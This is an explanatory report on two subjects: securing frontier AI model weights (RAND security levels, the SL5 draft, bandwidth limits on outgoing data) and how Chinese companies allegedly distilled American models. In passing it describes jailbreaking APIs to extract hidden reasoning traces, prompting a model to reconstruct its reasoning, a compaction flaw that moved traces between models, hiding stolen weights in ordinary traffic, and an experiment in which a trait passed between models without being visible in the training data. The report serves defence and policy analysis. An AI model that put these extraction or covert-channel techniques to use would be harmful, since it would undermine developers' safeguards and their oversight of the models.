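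The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A state may hold dozens of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and one can be enough to get through a layer. RAND says only that a system at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The move from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders. A company at SL2 might stop most hackers and still lose its weights to one resentful engineer. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a standard for certifying companies.

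RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) translates SL3 into 262 specific controls, adapted from a US government catalogue that many security teams already use. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed for a company to put in place within six to 12 months.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND published a companion study on algorithmic insights in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain a developer's unpublished methods and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A company would apply these levels in addition to its weight security.

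According to the study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better algorithms. At that rate, a developer with two years of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power that others would need.

A company can keep its weights in one building, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exploiting people and other non-technical weaknesses as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. An employee can give away a method in a conference talk or over a drink without meaning any harm.

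Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing a project so that few people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond good industry practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of documents, separated networks and an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 include shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

Such rules would interfere with research more than securing a file does, because researchers make progress partly by sharing their findings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might sensibly choose WSL4 (their name for SL4 when it applies to weights) but only ISL2 for its ideas. A patient rival with enough chips could then collect the methods and train its own model.

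### A first draft of a standard for SL5

RAND's 2024 study listed what SL5 would involve but left most of the engineering open. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

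The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. To resist such an attacker, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", smaller networks inside it with tighter rules, each within a single building. The surrounding rooms would have no windows, wireless devices or gaps in the walls, and shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off.

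Version 0.1, dated March 2026, mainly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. The draft is therefore a plan for keeping that option open, and it doesn't describe how any company works now.

### The main defences

#### Fewer copies and fewer people

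A company can't guard a copy it has forgotten about. In one of RAND's examples, someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records of 17.5 million people. AI developers have the same problem with backups, researchers' temporary copies, and intermediate versions from training. At SL2, the company keeps track of every copy, and at SL3 it also keeps them all in one central store.

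RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company had to cut the number sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To get around this disagreement, RAND proposes letting many people use the weights through software that returns results but not the weights themselves. A researcher could then test or retrain a model without being able to copy it.

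Thiergart and colleagues go further by allowing only tested, cryptographically signed code to run inside their enclaves and banning interactive programming there. A researcher who wanted to examine how a model works internally would have to submit code and wait. These rules protect the weights from careless and malicious code, but they slow down research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

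#### Approval by two people

When any sensitive action needs two people's consent, one corrupt employee or stolen login is not enough to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two approvals for critical operations on protected models, at least one of them from someone in their most thoroughly vetted group. The system can enforce this by splitting a secret key between two people so that neither half works alone. Two authorised people must also be present in the building at all times.

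Two people can conspire to get around a two-person rule, and NIST, the US standards agency, suggests rotating the pairs to make that harder. A busy colleague may also approve a request without understanding it. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who finds a flaw in the software that checks the approvals, so it has to be combined with other protections.

#### Encryption while the model runs

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and during transfer. But a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run a model, and an intruder who controls the server might read them then. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, which the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, cannot access. The hardware receives the decryption key only after a remote checker verifies that it is genuine and running approved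 software.

RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly regarded this as the next step. In 2024 the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use, and two years later Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial products. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the separate main processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips can withstand physical tampering. An attacker may also be able to combine several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights.

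Encryption also stops protecting the weights if a thief gets the key. Many experts think the faint electrical and radio signals from a computer carry far too little information to leak terabytes of weights. But a key is much smaller, and someone who obtains it from these signals can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights later. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, argues for dedicated hardware to protect weights in settings where today's confidential computing isn't strong enough. It calls defence against the top attackers "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

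#### Insider programmes

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. A programme to counter them combines background checks, training, monitoring of access to sensitive systems, and a team that can act on warning signs. Such a programme might have caught Linwei Ding sooner at Google, where he went on copying for almost a year.

Loyalty to the company is a weaker protection than it seems, because a recruiter can lie about who they work for. RAND notes that a spy could pose as a campaigner to an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, or as an advocate of openness to one who thinks the company is too secretive. The employee might then help a foreign state while believing they were helping a good cause. A capable state can also train someone years in advance and have them apply for a job, so colleagues would see no change in behaviour.

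Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers by what they can access. The lowest tier gets basic checks, while the highest gets interviews with verified referees, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems, and restrictions that continue after employment ends. Employment and privacy laws limit these measures, and the limits vary by country. Private employers also lack a government's access to intelligence files. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

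#### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's size helps the defender. If hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, a thief needs a long time to send them out, even if nobody notices the attempt.

A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Transferring it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 93 days. That gives the security team three months to notice, and the developer may have moved on to a better model by the time the thief has finished.

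These figures are for an exact copy, but a thief may not want one. The thief could round the weights first, as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model, which would make the file smaller but the model slightly worse. People who run open-weight models at home routinely do this.

| Size of the file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 terabytes (a larger model) | 8.9 hours | 370 days |
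| 1 terabyte (a trillion weights at 8 bits) | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 0.5 terabytes (the same model at 4 bits) | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| 0.1 terabytes (a tenfold reduction) | 13 minutes | 9 days |

The tenfold reduction is only an illustration, and shrinking a particular model that far might leave it too damaged to be worth stealing. But a thief can accept drawbacks that a company serving customers would not, such as a file that takes weeks to unpack or a model that needs some retraining. So a developer who bases the limit on the size of its own working file may be overestimating how much time it has.

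The other difficulty is that a limit on outgoing data must leave room for the answers customers pay for. A service that produces 100 billion tokens of answers a day, at about four bytes per token, would send out 400 gigabytes a day, or an average of 37 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would block more than 97% of those answers, while a limit of 37 megabits per second would let a terabyte through in two and a half days.

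The developer can also compress the service's answers. If they were shrunk to a quarter of their size, a connection of about 9 megabits per second would be enough, and sending the weights out at that speed would take ten days. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and attract attention immediately. A thief who used only a tenth of it, hiding pieces of the weights in what looked like normal traffic, would need 100 days. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would cut that to ten days.

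Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer would otherwise need other controls. They suggest reducing the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending summaries instead of raw results. Their standard is mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally for AI research, which requires sending out far less data than running a public chatbot. The defence is therefore weakest for the most widely used models.

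*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that services open to the public also check whether outgoing answers are ones the model would really have produced, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in them. This is meant to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a company move from SL3 to SL4.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting how much data a service can send out. Some thought such limits extremely useful with almost no downside, while others thought them useless and severely damaging to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, both could be right, depending on how much data the service has to send. Network limits can't stop a person from walking out with a disk, so guards, searches and a ban on personal devices remain necessary. Isolation can also fail. One expert told RAND that tests detected about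 300 unintended connections a year on classified networks, which should have no contact with the internet.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's commitments were among the more specific. In May 2025 it announced that it had put its "ASL-3" protections in place for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The measures included approval by two people for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, which is Anthropic's own scale and not RAND's.)

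*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's goal for ASL-3, which was to be highly protected against most attempts at theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The goal did not cover states that designed an attack specifically for Anthropic, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. The list of attackers it did cover roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the quoted wording shows what it had promised up to then.

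The framework Google DeepMind published in February 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level Google itself had reached. Google also argued that strict security at one company would achieve much less if its competitors didn't adopt it too.

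OpenAI's April 2025 framework required strong security controls for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. OpenAI used its own categories and did not tie the controls to RAND's levels, so an outsider can't easily tell whether they were meant to protect against a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

Independent assessments are less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues found that security varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitment about it. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The December 2025 assessment gave Anthropic 10% for how well it matched its danger thresholds with measurable security thresholds, because it offered only a vague figure for how much it would spend.

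RAND's 2024 assessment was slightly more favourable. Many of its experts believed that AI companies had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels, though this was their impression and not the result of an inspection. The 2026 break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI don't establish whether companies have adopted these measures, since nobody has shown that the break-ins tested the defences around the weights. The public evidence is compatible with some companies having reached SL3 but doesn't establish that any has. There is no good reason to assume that a leading developer could stop a state's top-priority operation.

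### Could a company reach SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It judged that nobody could use products on the market and normal industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts RAND drew on disagreed widely. At the extremes, some considered the SL3 measures enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

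RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that companies could now use proven technology to build purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. Some of them communicate through data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs verify the most critical components.

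The two conclusions concern different systems, so they are easier to reconcile than they appear. The 2024 study covered a model's whole life, including training, research and public use over the internet. The 2026 design protects a trained model in a building with limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, and accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use. RAND's researchers also call for detailed design and prototyping, so their confidence is based on a plan rather than on attempts to break into a working facility.

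A developer's research department is much harder to secure, because it changes its software constantly and hundreds of people may want to work with the latest model. Thiergart and colleagues try to protect research speed by keeping most experiments outside the enclaves, where code can run without a full human review. Their rules could still make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because this sends enormous amounts of data between buildings, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. They speculate that sites might exchange updates by courier once a day, a drastic change from how developers train models now.

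Estimates of how much these measures would slow research are largely guesswork. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the harm varied widely. A company that adopted such measures alone might fall behind a less careful competitor, which gives every company a reason to wait. But secure buildings take years to plan and chipmakers need years to add security features to their products, so a developer that waited for proof of a serious attack would be too late to prevent it.

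Government help would make some of the work easier. States can run deeper background checks than companies can, and they control certain encryption devices that only agencies and their contractors may use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers could get such help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may be unachievable without it. Governments could also make security compulsory, which would remove the disadvantage of acting first. Another RAND study looked at how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, to draw lessons for AI.

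A company that depends on its government for security will find it hard to keep that government away from its model weights. In setting its security levels, RAND assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder where intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations in their own country.

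## How are capabilities copied without taking the weights?

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers without having the weights, so isolated networks and two-person rules do nothing to stop this kind of copying.

### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a way to train a second model, usually a smaller one, on those probabilities. They called it knowledge distillation. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

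Give both models the same prompt and the same beginning of an answer. Let v stand for any token that could come next, T(v) for the probability the teacher gives it, and S(v) for the probability the student gives it. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as possible:

D = Σ T(v) × log [ T(v) ÷ S(v) ]

Σ sums over every token in the vocabulary, and log is the natural logarithm. D is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they differ more.

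For example, after the words "the fever is probably due to", the teacher might assign probabilities of 60% to flu, 30% to malaria and 10% to dengue, while the student assigns 40%, 20% and 40%. D is then about 0.23. Training on this one position can correct all three of the student's probabilities at once, including its serious overestimate of dengue.

A customer of a closed model doesn't normally get such a list. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this original form of distillation is impossible through an API, because the provider doesn't reveal the necessary information. The customer gets text, and can only train the student to predict that text. The quantity to minimise is then the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answer:

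L = −Σ log S(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, S(yₜ) is the probability the student gives that token given the prompt and earlier tokens, and Σ sums over positions. If the teacher wrote "flu", that position contributes −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and training raises the student's probability for flu. This one answer doesn't show that malaria was a serious possibility.

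A customer who asked the same question a thousand times would get "malaria" about 300 times, and a student trained on all the answers would approach the teacher's probabilities. On average, L equals D plus an amount that depends only on the teacher, so both methods push the student toward the same result. Text carries less information per token, so the copier needs more of it. However, any model can train on text, while comparing probabilities is harder when the two models divide words into tokens differently.

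A company that wanted to copy a rival model's programming skill would write thousands of programming tasks, send them to that model, discard the solutions that failed a test, and train its own model on the rest. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers also using American models to clean up training data and to grade the answers of a model in training. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language takes a very capable grader.

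People now call all of this distillation, although cleaning and grading involve no imitation of the teacher's answers.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A modern model usually writes out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a hard question. If the answer to a competition maths problem is 204, a student model trained on the answer alone has one number to predict and may simply memorise it. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives the student 5,000 predictions to learn from, which cover setting up the problem, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Whoever is copying the model can also discard any trace that doesn't end in 204, which takes little effort and removes much of the bad reasoning.

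Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused it of obtaining hidden traces by jailbreaking the API, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions.

A copier can also ask a model to reconstruct its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it is still good training material if the steps are sound.

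In October 2026 the security firm Xint described a weakness in how OpenAI's service handled reasoning traces. The weakness involved compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue working on it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move traces from one model to another, which could have made it cheaper to distil a rival model. Hiding a trace from the customer's screen may therefore not protect it if other parts of the service still handle it. The demonstration is not evidence that any Chinese company used the method.

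### The accusations up to the summer of 2026

According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. OpenAI had published little evidence by then.

Three American developers published accusations or findings in February 2026. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning traces. CNAS notes that Google did not identify who was behind it. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil frontier models. OpenAI added that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to a summary of Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China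 Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Anthropic gave the most detail. Its total of over 16 million exchanges breaks down very unevenly:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
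| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The speed alone is weak evidence of distillation, because a business using Claude for its own work might also switch quickly to a better version. The main evidence is that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

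Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, though outsiders can't check the attributions. In the same post, it used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

The White House addressed the subject on 23 April in a memo called NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. In it, Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information about deliberate campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China", as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claims that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. He described the use of jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. A State Department cable later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports. Anthropic had named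 the same three companies two months earlier, so the names alone don't show that the government had its own evidence, though it may have.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on its models and dated it from 22 April to 5 June. If Anthropic is right, the campaign was bigger than MiniMax's and ran for six weeks, starting two months after Anthropic announced new detection systems. That summer Kratsios also accused Moonshot of trying to copy proprietary functions of Anthropic's Fable model (Defense One).

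Not all American companies supported these accusations. On 24 July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers to distinguish unauthorised data collection from ordinary methods of building models. Some signatories benefit from open models or sell the chips that run them. In August, Meta released its own open-weight model and said it had used distillation throughout training.

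Companies outside China also distill models against providers' wishes. According to OpenAI's account of a lawsuit, reported by Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that the American firm xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. This is one of the best-supported cases, because an admission in court is better evidence than a company's reading of its own logs.

### Six companies in one advisory

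The most detailed official accusation is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies released it on 8 September as AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The model names in the Z.AI entry come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

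| Company | Period | American models named | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini and 4 Nano; GPT-5; Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 in reasoning, writing, legal work and other tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Training Kimi K2 (with GPT-4o data) and Kimi K3 (with Fable 5 data) |
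| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's programming, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Improving M2's reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex and 5.2 | Improving Step 4's coding and ability to carry out tasks |
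| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The companies reached these models through several routes at once, including cloud services and proxies that resell access, known as transfer stations. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. They also tested whether a provider had started to degrade its answers.

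Some of the entries are inconsistent. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve models on its list came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the "mid-2025" date the agencies give for the end of the campaign. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025. If so, most of the list doesn't help explain how DeepSeek made the original R1, the model that alarmed American investors.

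The Moonshot list also has problems. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models, but "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies list separately. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt for free. Part of the MiniMax entry is about engineers using Claude Code for ordinary programming, which may well have broken Anthropic's rules but is different from training a model on Claude's answers.

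These slips make it unwise to treat the list as a precise record of what each company trained on, but they don't make the central accusation false. The Alibaba entry also can't confirm Anthropic's June complaint, because the entry covers late 2025 and the complaint covers the following spring.

The agencies argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 had already stated that the figure covered only the official training of the model and excluded earlier research and experiments, but other people used it as if it covered more.

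### What "likely with Chinese government awareness" means

The agencies' phrase, "likely with Chinese government awareness", does not mean that Beijing directed the six companies. In US intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word that way, they saw a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government was unaware.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the claim of awareness is cautious compared with the detailed technical claims. Other accounts went further. CyberScoop, for example, said leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice.

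Officials could also have become aware just by reading the news, which carried the allegation after Anthropic named three companies in February 2026. The agencies' reference to awareness would be much stronger evidence if it referred to 2024 or early 2025, before the accusations were so public, but they gave no date. It is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese state runs these campaigns.

The Chinese embassy had already called the April memo slander, and its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Their silence isn't an admission, since a company that expects sanctions has good reason not to comment.

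No court has tested any of the accusations against the six. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies prefer lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That may be right, but a lawsuit would also force the American companies to show their logs and let the defendants challenge that evidence.

In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP concluded more broadly that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply training data to Chinese developers. The committees' chairmen wrote in the foreword that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, attributing to the government what the agencies had attributed to companies.

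The committees' report adds political weight to the accusation but doesn't independently confirm it. The committees drew on the September advisory and consulted frontier AI developers. They also obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as part of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, but such customers are unlikely to know how the models were trained. The committees may still know things that outsiders don't, because they spent seven months on the investigation and received classified briefings.

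### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, which may be short or very long. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion. His assumption suits long programming tasks, which made up much of the traffic, but nobody outside the companies knows the real average.

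| Campaign | At 2,000 tokens per exchange | At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 6.8 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 26 billion | 130 to 325 billion |
| The campaign Google described | 0.2 billion | 1 to 2.5 billion |

These amounts are small compared with the data used in pretraining, the first and larger of the two main phases of training. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain V3. Thirty-two billion tokens is about 0.2% of that, and 400 billion is less than 3%.

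Post-training, which makes the model a useful assistant, takes far less data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to train R1 on worked examples. Lambert's institute used 20 billion for its open model Olmo 3, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. The alleged MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns could therefore have supplied a large share of the examples a developer needs for post-training.

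DeepSeek's share of the extracted tokens, by contrast, comes to less than 4 billion even on the generous assumption, which is smaller than R1's whole set of examples. CNAS writes that the tokens would exceed that set by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three companies. An equal split of Lambert's estimate would exceed it by roughly 8 to 21 times, but the split was nowhere near equal. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and suspected that a small team had made them without much of the company knowing. DeepSeek may have collected more from other providers, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

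Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet, its mid-range model. At that rate, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000 and 400 billion would cost $6 million, and resold access is often cheaper. CNAS argues that the companies would be making a remarkable strategic error by running such campaigns if the campaigns didn't benefit them. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies expected some benefit, but the outputs cost so little compared with training a frontier model that even a modest benefit would justify buying them.

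### What transfers in experiments

The clearest experiments use a teacher model whose developer publishes everything. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from R1. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

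| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability on all three tests, while the smallest kept most of it on MATH and less than half on the other two. Epoch calculated that a model trained without distillation would have needed several times more pretraining compute (computing power) to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. These figures are too far apart for either to represent the general benefit of distillation.

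DeepSeek's R1 paper also contains a better-controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model with a long course of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. For a developer with a modest model and access to a strong teacher, copying was clearly the better use of effort. The paper adds that going beyond AI's existing limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

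Epoch found only patchy evidence on distillation that covered more than one or two tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled from larger ones, are nearly as popular with users as the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. From this evidence, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

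Lambert reports that researchers have seen many cases in which training a student model on a particular teacher model's answers made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Copying is also less useful for reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. A stronger model can write the tasks and grade the attempts, but the student must still generate the attempts, which uses most of the computing power.

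### Whether safeguards come across

Anthropic and Kratsios both warn that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but Anthropic reports no test of this. The warning is plausible because a collection of programming solutions contains almost no refusals.

A 2025 experiment suggests that behaviour can sometimes pass between models unnoticed. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model, but generally not otherwise. Claude and the Chinese models don't share a base model, so training them on Claude's code probably wouldn't pass on its caution in this way.

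Restrictions do transfer if the copier wants them. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. The new developer can also give a distilled model safety training. The model's safety depends mostly on what that developer adds, so the risk comes more from a careless or hostile developer than from the copying itself.

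### Is copying the core of the Chinese companies' strategy?

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows how much effort the companies put in, but not how much their models improved as a result.

To measure directly how much distillation improves a model, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious threat, admits that analysts have neither the Chinese companies' base models nor their data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, and lag more on abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if the companies had copied the skills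 that are easiest to copy, but also if they had spent limited money on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS relies partly on statements by Chinese experts. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, urged Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that copying is widespread. CNAS also notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed, which would make American models a natural substitute. This is decent evidence that many developers copy and that some depend on it, but it doesn't show how far behind they would be if they didn't.

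Independent researchers mostly give distillation a smaller role. Lambert would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. He works on open models and uses distillation himself, so he has some interest in defending it, but he also explains in detail where it helps. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes text from frontier models as an excellent way to start training a model to reason, but argues that such text is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Epoch compares companies that differ tenfold in computing power and guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

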